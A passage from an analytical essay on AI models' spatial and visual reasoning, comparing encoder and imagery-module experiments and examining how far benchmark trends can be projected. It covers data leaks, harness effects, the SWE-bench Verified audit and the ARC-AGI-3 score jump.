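| CLIP | 55.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% | 29.0% |
| SigLIP | 54.9% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 48.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7% | 56.5% | 53.2% | 40.2% |
| AIMv2 | 56.2% | 60.3% | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Adding row and column positions made every version slightly better at relations but worse at counting. Across seven benchmarks and four encoders, it raised the score in 11 comparisons and lowered it in 17. The idea is sensible, but a language model trained on one-dimensional text may not be able to use the extra numbers. Alam and colleagues plan to check whether the two systems of positions conflict.

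They conclude that the encoder strongly affects spatial performance and that AIMv2 gives the most consistent improvement. Their results support a weaker claim. AIMv2 was far better than CLIP at counting, but almost the same on two other benchmarks and slightly worse on the remaining four. The original CLIP version scored highest of all versions on three of the seven benchmarks, including one where they say AIMv2 leads.

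Qwen2.5-VL, an open model of similar size, beat every LLaVA version on all seven benchmarks. On relations between objects it scored 89.1%, almost 29 points above the best LLaVA version. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the gap is much larger than any gain from changing the encoder alone. LLaVA's older training data may limit it more than its encoder does. The images were also only 256 pixels wide, which could hide the benefits of an encoder that records finer detail.

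### An outside imagination

People often solve rotation puzzles by picturing the object as it turns. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, tested whether a model would do better if a program did the picturing for it. They used 40 puzzles from SpatialViz-Bench. Each shows a stack of cubes, and the task is to pick which of three other stacks can't be a rotated copy of it. GPT-5.2 solved 50% on its own, compared with about 79% for people and 33% for guessing.

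The program, which they call an imagery module, holds a three-dimensional model of every stack and works with GPT-5.2 in a loop:

1. GPT-5.2 looks at the current pictures and issues a command such as "left:30", which turns a stack 30 degrees to the left.
2. The program turns the stack and returns a new picture.
3. GPT-5.2 records its reasoning so far, then issues another command or gives its answer.

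This removes the need to remember a three-dimensional shape or calculate how it looks from another side. GPT-5.2 still scored between 50% and 62.5% over ten runs, a gain of at most five puzzles. The newer GPT-5.4 did no better, at 45% to 52%. If remembering the shape and calculating its other views were the only obstacles, GPT-5.2 should have solved nearly every puzzle.

In another condition, Hayashi and Hirata let GPT-5.2 reset the stacks to a standard position, in which matching stacks look identical. Its score rose to between 85% and 97.5%. GPT-5.2 can therefore recognise a match once the stacks are aligned, but it has trouble finding the rotations that align them. In the normal condition, it used the new pictures to describe each stack in words, such as a flat square of four cubes with one underneath, and compared the descriptions. The researchers never saw it keep turning a stack until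 the two views matched.

A simpler test shows why. GPT-5.2 was given two pictures of the same object, which was turned 15 degrees in the second, and had to name the direction of the turn. It named one of the six directions correctly, and since it answered "right" four times, that may have been luck. A model that can't tell which way an object has turned can't use the result of one command to choose the next.

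This does not seem to be a limit of the transformer, because another transformer did much better. VGGT, a specialised network trained to work out camera positions from images, found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures showing the same stack from different sides. GPT-5.2 aligned only 14, even with the imagery module and up to 12 steps.

VGGT's training also carried over to a new kind of picture, from mostly realistic scenes to the test's computer-drawn cubes. But VGGT often failed on stacks that were tilted far or upside down, probably because the cameras in its training data were usually upright. Training gave it an ability that GPT-5.2 lacked, within the range of views that the data covered.

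Hayashi and Hirata infer that the problem in general models probably lies in training rather than architecture, but they end by calling for new architectures that keep track of space and shift their attention around an image. Their VGGT result isn't evidence that such architectures are needed, though it also doesn't show that a general model could learn the same skill without losing others.

### Reasoning with pictures

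A model could also draw or re-examine pictures while it reasons. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, a survey, divides such methods into three stages, which Hayashi and Hirata adopt. In the simplest, a model uses existing tools to inspect an image. In the next, it writes programs that alter or analyse the image. In the most ambitious, it generates new pictures without outside help.

Programs have produced the clearest gains, both for o3 on the ConceptARC pictures and for the coding agents on ActiveVision. These gains didn't require training the models on the puzzles, so they don't come from practice on similar examples. But the imagery module shows that even perfect pictures may not help a model that misreads them.

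Methods that let a model imagine pictures as it reasons are at an earlier stage. Researchers have trained models to produce pictures between steps of written reasoning, or to produce visual vectors that never become a picture. Hayashi and Hirata report that such steps help with visual problems, but give no results on whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar ones. When they asked four image-generating models to turn an object 30 degrees to the left, all four returned the original picture unchanged. If a model can't reliably draw the next view, imagining it would add errors to the model's reasoning.

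### How big the repairs are

The table sorts the repairs by the size of advance they would require.

| Repair | What it has achieved | Size of advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on generated puzzles | Large gains on similar puzzles, small or uneven gains elsewhere | Incremental |
| Reinforcement learning on spatial questions | A few more points on MindCube | Incremental |
| Programs that analyse images | Large gains for some models, still below people | Incremental |
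| A different encoder or position numbers | Better counting with one encoder, otherwise mixed results | Incremental |
| Teaching general models to track camera movement | Success in a specialised network only | Probably incremental |
| Imagining reliable pictures while reasoning | Some reported benefits, but failure on a simple rotation | Possibly a standard breakthrough |

Replacing the encoder changes the architecture, so it fails the narrow test for incremental engineering. It still counts as incremental because developers can swap in an existing encoder. Camera tracking is harder to classify. If a general model can learn it from examples of moving cameras, the fix is ordinary work on training data. If the model needs a new objective, the change is larger, though VGGT shows that it doesn't require abandoning the transformer.

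None of these repairs is a paradigm shift, and the experiments don't show that one is necessary. LeCun's joint-embedding design might learn to predict the next view better than current image generators, but these studies didn't test it.

The narrow transfer in Sophon is the main problem for the engineering view. By October 2025, developers had standard methods for generating practice puzzles for any identified weakness. But real spatial problems don't come from a fixed list. If each repair helps only with its own kind of puzzle, engineering can close the gap on one benchmark after another and still leave models unreliable on unfamiliar diagrams.

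## Whether benchmark trends can be projected forward

Khoja and Hiscott cite rising scores as a reason to expect ordinary development to close the visual gap, but they don't project those scores forward. On their subset of SPACE, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o to 70.8% for GPT-5, released 15 months later, an average gain of 1.8 points a month. If that rate continued, models would cover the remaining 18.1 points to the human average of 88.9% ten months after GPT-5's release, in about June 2026.

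A straight line can't hold for long, because this one passes 100% by the end of 2026. Forecasters often use a logistic curve instead, which is S-shaped and flattens as it nears a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100% and *p* is the share of correct answers, the curve assumes that

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

rises by the same amount every month. *L* was −0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-5, and it is 2.08 at the human average. It rose by 1.14 in 15 months and has another 1.19 to go, which would take about 16 months. This curve therefore reaches the human average in about December 2026.

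The table adds MindCube, where the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, and two more curves that fit the same scores.

| Assumption | SPACE reaches 88.9% | MindCube reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| Logistic curve from 0% to 100% | December 2026 | Spring 2029 |
| Logistic curve from chance (32.4%) to 100% | – | July 2027 |
| Logistic curve from 0% to 80% | Never | Never |

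Every curve passes exactly through both known scores, because two scores are enough to fix its position and speed. The forecaster has to assume the floor and the ceiling. On MindCube, raising the floor from zero to the chance level makes the projected date for matching people almost two years earlier. With a ceiling of 80%, the curve shows the same improvement from 2024 to 2025 but never reaches the human score.

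A third score could easily fit the wrong curve. For February 2026, the straight line predicts 82% on SPACE, the ordinary logistic curve 79% and the curve with the low ceiling 75%. Those predictions are at most 7 points apart, but GPT-5's published scores on MindCube differ by 12 points depending on who ran the test. Using the lowest of those scores, 47.6%, moves the date when the straight line reaches the human score on MindCube from 2027 to 2032. The human score of 95% is also uncertain, since Epoch AI takes it from a diagnostic subset of the questions.

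The date that the linear projection gave for SPACE has already passed, so testing a 2026 model on the same subset would show whether the projection was right.

### How scores can rise faster than ability

A forecast also assumes that a higher score means a better model. Benchmark over-optimisation breaks that link, and it can happen in several ways.

The simplest is a leak. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in the training text, and a model may then recall an answer it was supposed to work out.

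Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents developers from training models on them, but developers can still train on similar questions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games, describes how. A developer asks a model to write and solve new puzzles in the style of a benchmark, uses a program to check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this process can produce millions of puzzles, enough that some will closely resemble the private ones.

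The foundation believes that something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle written as rows of digits, called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. That doesn't prove that Google generated practice puzzles, or that the exposure raised the model's scores by much.

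Developers can also tune a model to a scoring rule. AA-Omniscience, for example, rewards a model for abstaining when it is less than 50% confident. Abstaining when unsure is useful, but a model trained to do so only on short factual questions may still guess when writing a long report or answering a question that contains a false assumption.

Finally, scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Epoch AI finds that the harness matters as much as the model's ability. A trend line based on scores from different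 harnesses therefore combines progress in models with progress in harnesses.

MindCube's leaderboard has a similar problem because it mixes general models with models trained specifically for spatial tasks. Targeted training was enough to lift a small open model above GPT-5 on this benchmark. The best scores could therefore keep rising even if general models stopped improving.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

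The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems for faults. Scores rose quickly at first, but the best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

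OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name missing from the description, and so rejected other solutions that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

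By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest score a model can fairly reach is about 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so their scores had almost no room left to rise. Anyone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have taken the lack of further gains as a sign that the models had stopped improving.

Some models solved faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

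OpenAI then checked for leaks directly. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns of conversation to get another model to reproduce anything it had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that had been in their training data, but it did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

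The benchmark therefore both understated and overstated ability, and the total score can't separate the two errors. OpenAI stopped reporting it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

### The dispute over Gemini 4

On 30 September 2026, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when Google's own employees used it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the model had trouble with certain coding tasks. Two of them thought "benchmaxxing" had affected it, meaning that engineers had focused more on getting good scores than on making a useful product.

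Google replied that it would be inaccurate to say Gemini 4 underperforms in areas such as coding. An employee familiar with the model's development told Bloomberg that a "large consensus" inside the company held that Gemini 4 was at the frontier. The employee also denied that the model struggled with messy, real-world code.

Neither side gave Bloomberg a measurement that would settle the matter. The complaints were about code and the design of apps and websites, not about facts or pictures, and one of Bloomberg's sources praised the model's handling of video and other non-text material. The dispute is therefore no direct reason to doubt Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate. But as Bloomberg notes, customers often judge models by their benchmark scores, so developers are tempted to raise those scores because a company can profit from a higher one even if the product hardly improves.

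### What private questions can detect

Some evidence suggests that models are not over-optimised for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. If leaks had inflated a model's results, the model should do better on the public questions. Across the 86 models tested when version 1.1 came out in October 2026, the public and private net scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower.

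Leaked public questions therefore can't have raised scores much across the field. One model could still have benefited substantially, because a ten-point advantage would change the average by only about 0.1 points. The comparison was also probably made too early to include Gemini 4 Carbon, which now has the highest net score.

The check can't detect over-optimisation that raises scores equally on the public and private sets. If both sets contain the same kind of question, training a model on thousands of similar questions, or training it to abstain in this particular format, would raise both scores. Researchers would need a different kind of test to detect this, such as one requiring long answers about the same subjects.

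Public and private scores would also agree if the private questions had leaked. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers not to retain its questions, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It therefore treats a shrinking difference between public and private scores as a possible warning sign.

### Why the last errors cost the most

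Even if a score measures the ability perfectly, progress may slow. In pretraining, a model's prediction error tends to follow a power law. If *C* is the amount of computing power, the error is roughly

*E* = *k* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *k* and *b* are constants. Suppose that errors on a benchmark followed the same rule with *b* = 0.3, a value chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then halve the error.

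| Computing power | Error | Points gained | Extra computing power per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | – |
| 10 | 20% | 20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 | 180 |

The model improves at every step, but each point of improvement takes 20 times as much scaling as it did in the step before. With a smaller *b*, each tenfold increase would remove a smaller share of the errors. Real benchmarks don't follow the formula this neatly, because the power law describes how well a model predicts text. A small improvement in prediction can have a large effect on some tasks and none on others.

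Rare cases also slow progress. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, 100 with the same cause and 100 that each have a different cause. Fixing the shared cause removes half the errors, but each later fix removes only one. Errors about obscure birthdays are like the second group, because learning one birthday doesn't help with the next. Visual puzzles may be partly like this too, since training on Sophon's dot patterns carried over to only some other tasks.

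On ActiveVision, the test of scanning and tracing, moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest reasoning setting added seven correct answers out of 85 at nearly a hundred times the cost, or about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, reaching the human score of 96.1% would take about 21 more tenfold increases, which nobody could afford. This projection rests on only two points and concerns longer reasoning, not more training. It suggests that longer reasoning is the wrong method for these puzzles. Letting models write image-analysis programs raised the best score to 50.6% for a few dollars per question, so a change of method can matter far more than the earlier trend.

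### A jump that trend lines missed

ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the opposite mistake of assuming that a low score will stay low. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

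| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

A straight line through the scores from March and 9 July predicts about 11% for early September and doesn't reach 100% until about 2030. A logistic curve predicts about 25% for September. Astra far exceeded both predictions, even with the less favourable harness.

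Results on the previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, would not have helped predict ARC-AGI-3 scores either. In July, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% against 90.4%), but its score on ARC-AGI-3 was only about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's.

Part of the jump comes from the scoring formula. On each completed level, a model scores

(human actions / model's actions)²

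up to a small bonus for beating the human figure. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25%, and if it needs 50, it gets 4%. A model could therefore complete every level slowly and still have a very low score.

But the formula probably isn't the main cause. According to ARC Prize, the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. Scores can therefore rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. If a game takes 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will succeed in 12% of games, while one that gets each right 99% of the time will succeed in 82%.

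The harness explains much of the rest. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting, and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the "low" setting. The model was the same in each comparison, so the gains came from better memory between turns.

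The 100% in November should be compared with Astra's higher score, because *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The benchmark was already saturated by then, so the last increase gives almost no information about progress in the autumn.

The result also surprised the designers, who had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. A higher score can also cost less. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost of the run fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it.

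We don't know how much of this progress came from practice on similar games. The designers made the private games different from the public ones to make such practice less useful, but developers had almost six months to study the format before Astra came out. ARC Prize considers the result a real advance in generalisation, and adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

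### Numbers, not pixels

ARC-AGI-3 is a visual test for people, but according to ARC Prize's documentation, each frame reaches an agent as structured text in which every cell is an integer from 0 to 15. A harness could turn those numbers into a picture, but ARC Prize also tests models that can't process images.

Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its harness without using screenshots. This self-reported figure is far above the 30.16% that ARC Prize measured with its own harness. If it is even roughly right, a model can master the benchmark's games without a vision encoder. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore evidence of better spatial reasoning, memory and planning, but not of better visual perception, so it doesn't show that Astra could follow a tangled rope in a photograph.

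There is some dispute over whether the numbers themselves hold models back. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that they don't, because models with the right hand-built harness can solve games in this format. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, disagrees. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different forms:

| What the model received | Actions | Outcome |
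|---|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200–300 | Failed |
| A picture of the grid | 12–24 | Solved |
| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 | Solved |
| The same, with the ability to run programs | 6 | Solved |

People need about ten actions. The difference is striking, but Banwait ran only one trial on one level, and he was developing an agent based on the idea that perception is the main obstacle. On the ConceptARC puzzles, models did much better with digits than with pictures. Both results may be right, because ConceptARC requires the model to reproduce every cell exactly, while a player in a maze mainly needs to see which paths are open. Developers can choose whichever format suits the task, so this obstacle looks like an engineering problem.

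### What makes a trend more trustworthy

A projection deserves more confidence if it rests on many models instead of two, all tested with the same questions, prompt, harness and reasoning effort. Researchers should also repeat each test to distinguish real gains from luck. ARC Prize reports a single run for each result, which hardly matters for a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% but would matter for a gain of two or three percentage points.

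The questions need checking as well. An audit of the answers and a human score on the same questions show where a curve should flatten. Private questions also help, especially if they differ in kind from the public ones, but a difference in scores between the two sets is hard to interpret without knowing which set is harder. This can be unclear, as with ARC-AGI-3. According to the April paper, the public games are easier than the private ones, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, they are harder than the private games used for commercial models.

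The most convincing sign that a benchmark trend can be projected forward would be a simultaneous rise in scores on tests that developers had no reason to train for. A model that improved on MindCube, for example, should also improve on new tasks about unfamiliar rooms, and on the hardest types of question as well as on average. It also helps to know whether the method changed during the trend, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

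AA-Omniscience comes closer to this standard than any other series in this debate, with dozens of models, a common prompt and private questions. But Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October 2026, so a trend in net scores must restart from that date. SPACE has only two scores, one of them from an internal test.
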